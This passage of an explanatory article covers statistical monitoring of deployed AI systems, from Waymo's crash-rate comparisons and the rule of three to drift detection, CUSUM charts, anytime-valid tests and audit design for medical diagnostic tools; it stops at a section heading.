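Other researchers have compared driverless cars with people who do similar work. Cruise based its *human ridehail crash rate benchmark* on 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo considers such comparisons useful but says no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover enough kinds of crash.

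Empty cars further complicate injury comparisons. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, whereas 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Across several companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When only driverless cars with people in them were counted, the share rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 22 points, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did, empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

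Software changes are a particular difficulty for monitoring. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so data from older miles may reflect a different product. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate its total and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but pooling can hide a recent decline in safety. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the latest 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.69. A pooled comparison is therefore suited to assessing whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but poorly suited to detecting whether a recent update made the cars less safe.

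### Rare deaths and the rule of three

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit for the rate of an event that has not yet happened, shows why.

Suppose a tool has read scans from *n* diseased patients with metal implants and has missed none of them. If its true chance of missing such a patient is *p*, and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

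(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. If the tool has missed none of 60 patients, its miss rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

The same reasoning applies to miles. If deaths occur at a steady rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which equals 5% when *rm* is about 3. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND set *r* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

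One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate was 80% below the human rate would take nearly 1.4 billion miles with no deaths. If a fleet had deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

The IIHS data show that a short record without deaths can prove little. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true fatal crash rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with roughly a one in three chance of none.

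The required distance also depends on what researchers count. RAND's human rate counts deaths nationwide. The IIHS rate of 2.2 counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, only in the cities where Waymo drives and excluding freeways. Against that rate, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Waymo's researchers, provides benchmarks for such comparisons in the 50 most populous urban areas in the US.

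Because deaths are so rare, monitoring has to rely mostly on injuries, airbag deployments and other more frequent events. This is reasonable if the events that cause minor harm also cause deaths, but it would fail for a system that prevented many small collisions while occasionally making a catastrophic mistake. Waymo reduces this risk by placing deaths and serious injuries in a single category. It has also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can supplement road data, but they cover only crashes that human drivers have already had.

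### Better than average, but not the best

A driving system can be safer than the average human driver but less safe than a good one. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human average does not make a service "safe", since the average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks driverless taxis must become "magnitudes safer" to expand. In some of its other research, Waymo uses a stricter comparison, an imagined driver who is sober and watching the danger.

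Whether the average is a fair standard depends on whom the system replaces. Suppose a hospital's general radiologists find 78% of diseased patients and its one specialist finds 93%. A tool that reads scans without a radiologist and finds 90% would help the generalists' patients but harm the specialist's, so the hospital could use it only for the generalists' patients. A driverless taxi might replace a tired driver on one trip and a careful one on the next, and nobody can sort the trips beforehand. In that case, the average is a sensible test of the total effect if the people who use the taxis are reasonably typical.

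Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports allowing a system onto the road, but the company must still fix faults that a good driver would not have. Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release through a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not treat its crash comparison as proof of this.

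### New kinds of harm

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite the company's excellent crash statistics. On 5 November, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that regulators called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause the service and make changes.

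The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. A car that drives among road workers without touching anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes. Waymo's researchers have since estimated human crash rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but even a comparison with these rates would show the danger only after a collision, so a regulator who waited for a significant rise in the crash rate would not act until workers had been injured.

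In a more serious case in 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably adding to her injuries. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. This event counts once in a crash rate, like any other injury crash, even though it resulted from a failure that few human drivers would share and that every car running the same software could repeat.

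Comparing the types of crash as well as the number can help reveal such differences. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In rear-end collisions serious enough to count, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Waymo's own data are consistent with this. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. A change in this mix after a software update could point to a new fault even if the total stayed the same.

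A hospital can face the same problem without any change in its total. Suppose radiologists catch 810 diseased patients with the tool and 780 without it. The tool might have led them to catch 50 patients they would have missed and to miss 20 they would have caught, for a net gain of 30. On these numbers the tool is still worth using, but the 20 misses have a specific cause that someone may be able to correct. The hospital would find that cause only by examining individual errors alongside the monthly rate.

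### When the human benchmark moves

Human performance changes as well. Scanlon and colleagues report that US roads had 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. A driverless fleet that matched the drivers of 1976 would now have almost three times the death rate of human drivers. The rate has not fallen steadily, however, and the 2024 figure is higher than the 1.09 that RAND used. This makes the test easier, because the distance a fleet must cover without a death falls from 275 million miles to 250 million.

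A fixed benchmark makes it simple to follow a system over time, but it gradually stops describing what would happen without the system. Updating the benchmark corrects this, but a system can then fail without having changed. Suppose new scanners allow radiologists working without the tool to catch 830 diseased patients a month instead of 780, while those who use it continue to catch 810. The tool still matches its baseline, but radiologists now catch 20 fewer patients a month with it than without it, perhaps because they trust it when it leaves a scan unflagged. The hospital can discover this only if its radiologists continue to read some scans without the tool. Those readings need careful interpretation, since radiologists who have relied on the tool for years may have lost some skill, and a lower human benchmark would make an unchanged tool look better.

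## Drift, and telling a real decline from chance

Suppose the hospital's scan-reading tool found 90% of diseased patients at launch but only 82% of those confirmed last month. The tool may have become less accurate, or last month may have included an unusual number of difficult scans. A lasting decline often comes from drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between those data and the right answer. Statistical tests help the hospital tell a lasting decline from chance variation.

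Drift does not always reduce accuracy. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites Vela and colleagues, who found that performance fell over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. Those combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many medical tools will decline.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

X stands for a model's inputs, such as the pixels of a scan, and Y for the right answer, such as whether the patient has a disease. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how common the disease is, and P(Y | X) the chance of disease given a particular scan. P₁ refers to the time of launch and P₂ to a later time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three types of drift.

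- **Covariate shift:** P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X). The inputs change, but any given input means the same as before. This happens when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones.
- **Label shift:** P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y), while P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y). The disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but diseased patients' scans look the same as before, and so do healthy patients' scans.
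- **Concept drift:** P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X), while P₁(X) = P₂(X). The same input now has a different right answer, for example because a new clinical guideline changes who counts as having the disease.

Real changes often mix these types. A scanner upgrade alters the images, which looks like covariate shift, but it can also change P(Y | X) if a pixel pattern that used to indicate a tumour now also appears in healthy tissue. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing for label shift before concept drift. If both may be present, a hospital can compare old and new scans separately among diseased and healthy patients, because label shift leaves the scans within each group unchanged and concept drift does not. This comparison needs enough confirmed cases in both groups.

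### When the disease becomes rarer

Pure label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged but alters positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At launch, 10% of the hospital's scans show the disease, and the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If prevalence falls to 2%, it gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Of the month's 10,000 scans, 200 now show the disease, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 scans that don't show it. Sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are all still 90%, but more than five in six flags are false alarms.

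The fall in prevalence also worsens calibration. A score that meant a 50% risk of disease at launch would now mean a risk of about 16%. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which models that predict kidney injury continued to rank patients well, but their risk estimates became less accurate. Rescaling the scores can often correct such errors without retraining the model.

Performance also drifted in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) analysed 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The positive predictive value of a high-risk score fell from 18.3% to 14.3%,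 which meant about 18,000 more false alarms, but sensitivity did not change notably.

The lower outcome rate alone would have cut the positive predictive value to about 15%, so it accounts for most of the decline. Much of the rest occurs because the model ranks patients and flags roughly the top tenth, so if fewer people fall ill, more of the flags must be false. Kolla and colleagues also found marked changes in 19 of the model's inputs, including telehealth use, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift.

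### When the equipment changes

A software upgrade on a scanner can quickly change a model's results. Between 2016 and 2019, a breast screening programme in north-east Scotland upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. Researchers later ran a commercial AI called Mia on images from 55,916 screenings. With a threshold adjusted for the site, Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women for further tests each month before the upgrade, and 24% to 39% afterwards.

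Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed below 8% throughout. The programme had upgraded the four machines at different times, and Mia's recall rate for each one rose after its upgrade, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the rise. The researchers used a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, which brought Mia's overall recall rate to 13%. At those thresholds, Mia would have flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

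*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a running system. In the winter of 2023–24, the team tested Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting its results influence care. They had set the AI's thresholds using images from around 2016. In the opening weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

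The team could not wait for complete cancer outcomes, so it monitored the recall rate, aiming to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After the team reset the thresholds, the AI met this target at one service, with a recall rate of 6.7%, but missed it at the other, with 10.0%. The first readers' recall rate was 4.7% at both services.

The AI's area under the curve was 0.98 on both the older and the newer images. This metric measures only ranking, so it did not show that the thresholds were wrong. Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of patients all contributed to the gap. They expect that adjusting thresholds can correct moderate drift but that larger changes in imaging may require retraining.

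*The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) reports that, after the same software update, some models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound images worked well while others generalised poorly. A hospital therefore has to test its own model after an update.

### When the definition of the disease changes

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is difficult to monitor because researchers and health agencies define it in several ways. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

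The researchers compared their hospital's results with the vendor's, not with earlier results from the same hospital, so this gap did not show that the model had become worse. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to identify sepsis. External tests of this first version gave areas under the curve ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

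Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. False alarms were still common, since only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

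In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition of sepsis alone can affect a model's measured performance. They ran the second version of the model on 198,494 visits within one health system and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve |
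|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital switched from the SEP-1 definition of sepsis to the Adult Sepsis Event definition, the model's measured performance would fall from 0.94 to 0.85 even though its scores had not changed. Dutta and colleagues checked the model's performance weekly for more than five months and found no drift.

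### Drift that accuracy figures do not show

Because confirmed diagnoses often arrive late, a hospital may also want to monitor the model's inputs. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their model checked for 14 abnormalities, and its average area under the curve barely changed during the first wave of the pandemic.

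They also reduced each X-ray to a set of numbers that summarised the image and the model's outputs, then tested whether recent sets differed from earlier ones. This method did detect a change during the first wave, but with a delay. Accuracy figures can miss such changes partly because they are averages. When the team simulated a different mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual abnormalities changed more.

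The drift test needed a lot of data, and its sensitivity varied between patient groups. With 4,000 X-rays in each set, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it did not detect even large increases. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Stable accuracy may also mean that the new images did little harm to the model's performance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) distinguishes changes that a test can detect, changes in information the model uses, and changes that make its results worse. The chest X-ray alarm showed only that the data had changed. Subasri and colleagues, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (2026), studied 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals and found that shifts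 in the data did cause a clinically meaningful loss of performance. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to confirm more diagnoses and recalculate accuracy, but not to retrain the model automatically.

### Testing against a tolerance margin

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is the assumption that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. If M₀ is the baseline performance, M₁ the current performance and τ the tolerance margin, the hypotheses are:

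H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

With a baseline sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, H₀ holds as long as the tool's true sensitivity is at least 85%. Without a margin, a test with enough cases will detect even a trivial decline, so a hospital with many thousands of confirmed cases might investigate a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5%.

Suppose the hospital confirms 200 diseased patients in a month and the tool flagged 164 of them, or 82%. If true sensitivity were exactly 85%, monthly results would vary around it with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The observed 82% is 1.19 standard errors below 85%. A result at least this low would occur by chance about 12% of the time (a p-value of about 0.12). By the common standard of 0.05, the hospital doesn't have enough evidence that the decline exceeds its margin.

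If the tool also flagged 82% in each of the next three months, the hospital would have 800 cases. The standard error would fall to about 1.3 points and the p-value to about 0.009, which would be strong evidence that sensitivity is below 85%. The first month alone would be strong evidence of some decline from 90% (p < 0.001), but not of a decline larger than five points.

These calculations treat 85% as a fixed minimum, which Dolin and colleagues call a specification threshold. If the hospital wants to know whether performance has fallen by more than five points since launch, it must also allow for uncertainty in the baseline. If the baseline was measured on 1,000 diseased patients, the p-values rise to about 0.15 after one month and 0.035 after four.

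The test also assumes that cases within each period are independent. If one poorly adjusted scanner produced many of the misses, the 800 cases would contain less information than 800 unrelated ones. If this clustering doubled the variance, the four-month p-value against the fixed minimum would rise from 0.009 to almost 0.05.

A high p-value does not show that the tool is safe. If true sensitivity had fallen to 82%, a test on 200 cases would detect the breach in only about one month in three. Failing to reject H₀ cannot demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues present their comparison with the baseline as a way to do so. A hospital that wants positive evidence should reverse the hypotheses and assume that sensitivity is below 85% until the data show otherwise. To pass, the tool would then have to flag at least 179 of the 200 patients. Even a tool whose sensitivity was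 still 90% would pass in only about two months out of three.

The number of confirmed cases therefore limits what a hospital can learn. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening. The two London services they studied found 73 during the whole test. A smaller hospital could pool results over a longer period, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden failure.

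The baseline should stay fixed unless the hospital has a good reason to change it. If the hospital reset it every year, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 86%, then to 82% and 78%, without any yearly drop exceeding a five-point margin.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm up to one time in 20. If true sensitivity is exactly at the 85% limit and the hospital tests each month's new cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing the cumulative total of cases every month also raises the risk of a false alarm. The four-month p-value of 0.009 has its usual meaning only if the hospital planned to test once, after four months.

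Monitoring many measures has a similar effect. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures, such as the age of its patients and the brightness of its images, and tests each one monthly at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Staff who investigate these alarms and find nothing may stop taking them seriously.

Control charts can reduce false alarms. The hospital plots each month's result and investigates any outside set limits, often three standard errors on either side of the baseline. If results are normally distributed and nothing has really changed, a point falls outside these limits about once in 370 checks. For a baseline of 90% and 200 cases a month, the lower limit is about 83.6%. The 82% result would trigger an investigation, but a tool that scored 84% every month might never trigger one.

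A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects smaller but persistent declines by adding up the shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the month's shortfall from the baseline, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the sum starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a chosen limit, h. In the following example, the baseline is 90%, k is 2.5 percentage points and h is 6.

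| Month | Sensitivity | Shortfall, xₜ | Running sum, Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 89% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 86% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 85% | 5 | 7.5 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in month 5, although no single month fell below the control chart's limit of 83.6%. A smaller h would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The alarm is evidence that sensitivity has declined from 90%, but it does not prove that sensitivity has fallen below 85%, so the hospital would still need to compare the size of the decline with its tolerance margin.

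Control charts came from manufacturing, where data are more uniform and engineers can control how they collect them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) points out that medical outcomes may arrive too late for a chart to be useful. It suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) mentions that researchers have also applied CUSUM to the inputs of medical AI, to identify images unlike those in a model's reference data.

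Anytime-valid tests let a hospital check its results as often as it likes while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version keeps a running product that starts at 1. The hospital multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.15, or 1.33, for each diseased patient the tool misses, and by 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94, for each one it flags. Each ratio is the probability of that result at a sensitivity of 80% divided by its probability at the minimum of 85%. If true sensitivity is at least 85%, the product has no more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the hospital can set its alarm at 20.

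This flexibility makes the test slower. If the tool flags 164 of 200 diseased patients every month, the product is only about 5 after four months and doesn't pass 20 until the eighth. A fall to 75% right after launch would typically push it past 20 within a month. But after a year of good results at 90%, the product would be so close to zero that the same fall could take another year to trigger an alarm. A hospital can restart the product regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum never falls below zero, though it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

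For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One such method, e-BH, can use the running products from anytime-valid tests. With 20 monitors and a 5% limit, a single monitor can raise an alarm alone if its product is at least 400, and two can raise alarms together if each product is at least 200. The hospital gets fewer false alarms but may take longer to notice a problem that affects only one measure.

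Dolin and colleagues also consider alternatives to hypothesis tests. A model that retrains itself continually can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses, and its errors are hard to trace to a particular version. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but its results depend on prior assumptions about how likely changes are. Conformal methods require fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed, but the order of the cases must carry no information. Dolin and colleagues consider this unrealistic in hospitals, where results from the same site or period tend to be related. Their own tests have a similar weakness because they assume that cases within each period are independent.

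### When a correct warning prevents the harm

All of these methods can mislead if doctors successfully act on a model's predictions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) explains that a model may stop being accurate once its warnings lead to effective treatment, because its training data came from patients who did not receive that extra treatment. The problem is serious for models that predict future events, but smaller for the scan-reading tool, because the disease it looks for is already present and a biopsy can still confirm it after the tool flags it.

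A hypothetical model predicts which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. Without treatment, 100 would. The model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags another 80 patients, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 50%. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 expected deteriorations. In the records, 60 patients deteriorated, and the model had flagged 40 of them. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 67% and its positive predictive value 25%. If treatment had worked for every flagged patient, both figures would have been zero.

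In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a model whose accuracy did not change. When the model's warnings raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might therefore abandon a model that was helping patients.

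They propose correcting the figures with an estimate of how far the model has changed the overall rate of harm. If D is the recorded harm and C is the change in its probability that the model caused, then:

True sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no warning) / (P(D) − C)

In the example, 60 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, 20 of them without a warning, and the model prevented another 40 deteriorations. C is therefore −0.04, and the formula gives 1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 80%, which is the true value.

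Estimating C is the hard part. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless or harmful. Researchers must adjust for every important difference between the two groups, and they cannot test whether they have found them all. Ansari and colleagues' method also works only for models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes Epic's sepsis model because it updates its score every 15 minutes.

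A more direct solution is to withhold the model's warnings for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy among them. Ansari and colleagues accept that this would work but warn that it may put patients at risk once the warnings are part of normal care. Hospitals could monitor patients' health instead, but a lack of improvement might mean that doctors ignored the warnings or had no effective treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends building models that predict what would happen under a stated treatment. Such models work best with data from randomised trials, which are often unavailable.

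Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A warning might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case even if the warning was wrong. The researchers found no noticeable change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four health systems were already using the old version's warnings, so the earlier rates may have contained the same bias.

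## Estimating accuracy when the right answer is late or missing

A hospital can calculate its scan-reading tool's sensitivity only if it knows which patients had the disease. Dolin and colleagues consider getting such ground truth the most notable unsolved difficulty in monitoring medical AI, because it often arrives late, costs too much or never arrives.

A slow-growing tumour that an AI tool misses may cause no symptoms for a year or more. A biopsy would give the answer sooner, but doctors cannot justify one for thousands of people who appear healthy. Radiologists could confirm each AI result as they work, but *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes that radiologists often resist such requests. Some decisions have no single right answer. For example, two dermatologists may reasonably choose different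 creams for the same patient's acne.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the tool's result affects which patients get a confirming test. Each month, the tool flags 1,800 of the hospital's patients, and biopsies confirm the disease in 900 of them. Another 100 patients with the disease are among the 8,200 the tool doesn't flag. If nobody checks the unflagged patients, the hospital knows only about the 900 diseased patients the tool flagged, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 90%. It would also appear to be 100% if the tool had flagged only 500 of the 1,000 diseased patients.

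Checking some unflagged patients doesn't solve the problem if doctors choose them because they look ill. Suppose a model flags 900 of 1,000 patients with a disease, a sensitivity of 90%, and the 100 missed cases are among 8,200 unflagged patients. Doctors order biopsies for 600 unflagged patients with symptoms and find 40 of the missed cases. If the hospital counts only the cases it knows about, it will estimate sensitivity at 900 / 940, or 96%. If it instead assumes that all 8,200 unflagged patients have the disease as often as those 600, it will estimate 547 missed cases and a sensitivity of 62%.

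### Random and stratified audits

In a random audit, every unflagged scan has the same chance of selection, so symptoms and scores cannot distort the sample. The hospital then scales up the result:

Sensitivity = flagged cases / (flagged cases + unflagged scans × share of audited scans that show the disease)

An audit of 400 unflagged scans would find about five cases, or 1.25%, which suggests about 103 missed patients among the 8,200 and a sensitivity of 90%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the number of missed patients runs from about 33 to 237, which puts sensitivity between 79% and 96%. If the hospital repeated the audit every month for a year and the tool's performance did not change, it would find about 59 cases, and the interval for sensitivity would narrow to roughly 87% to 92%.

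A stratified audit gets more information from the same number of readings. The hospital divides the unflagged scans into groups and samples more heavily where it expects to find more missed cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,200 scans scored just below the threshold for a flag and contain 80 of the missed cases, while the other 7,200 contain 20. Auditing 200 scans from each group would be about as precise as a simple random audit of 750 scans.

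The hospital must weight each group's results by the group's size. On average, the audit would find 16 cases in the first group and fewer than one in the second. If the hospital treated all 400 scans as one random sample, it would estimate about 340 missed patients and a sensitivity of 73%.

Stratification also works less well if the hospital is wrong about where the misses are. A new scanner might make some tumours look so normal that the tool gives them very low scores. Those misses would fall in the large group, where each case the auditors find stands for 36 patients, so the estimate would swing widely from month to month. Many commercial tools also report only whether they flagged a scan, not its score, so a hospital using one would have to group scans by something else, such as the scanner or the patient's age.

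### An audit of retinal screening in India

A screening programme in southern India has used random audits on a large scale. Its AI system, ARDA, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARDA had screened more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all the services using ARDA. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind Eye Hospitals patients screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023, less than 1% of all patients screened. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

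ARDA's sensitivity for the two most advanced stages of retinopathy was 97.0% (95% interval 92.6% to 99.2%), and its specificity was 96.4% (95.7% to 97.0%). It graded four advanced cases as moderate, but moderate cases are also referred, so every patient in the sample with advanced disease was referred. Brant and colleagues therefore report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%, or 3.7% when they also count diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

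The 0% miss rate comes from only 146 patients with advanced disease, so by the rule of three the true rate could be about 2%. The team estimates that ARDA has led to the referral of at least 22,200 such patients since 2019, and a 2% miss rate would mean it also missed about 450. Because the 146 cases average only about eight a quarter, one more miss would lower a quarter's sensitivity by 12 percentage points. The audit is therefore good evidence about the whole period, but a temporary decline could easily go undetected.

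The study's exclusions probably make ARDA look somewhat better than it is. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removes ambiguous cases where ARDA may have erred more often. Their accuracy figures also leave out photographs too poor to grade, which made up 13% of the total according to the ophthalmologists and 21% according to ARDA. Those patients still get a referral, so the result is mainly extra work for clinics and unnecessary trips for patients. The graders also saw the same photographs as ARDA, so both would miss disease outside the camera's field of view. Many of the authors worked for Google or Verily, ARDA's developers, but few other vendors have published anything comparable.

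Using three graders is expensive, but a single grader can be a poor source of ground truth. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, compared ordinary graders with a panel of retinal specialists. For disease that needed a referral, the graders had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 98%, while the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%.

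Even the graders' 2% false-positive rate would badly distort the hospital's audit. Among 400 unflagged scans, an auditor with the same error rates would find three or four of the five real cases and wrongly report disease in about eight healthy patients. The hospital would then estimate that 236 patients had been missed instead of 100, and that sensitivity was 79%. Because real cases are so rare among unflagged scans, the hospital should have a panel or a further test confirm each case that an auditor reports.

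### Labels from later records and radiology reports

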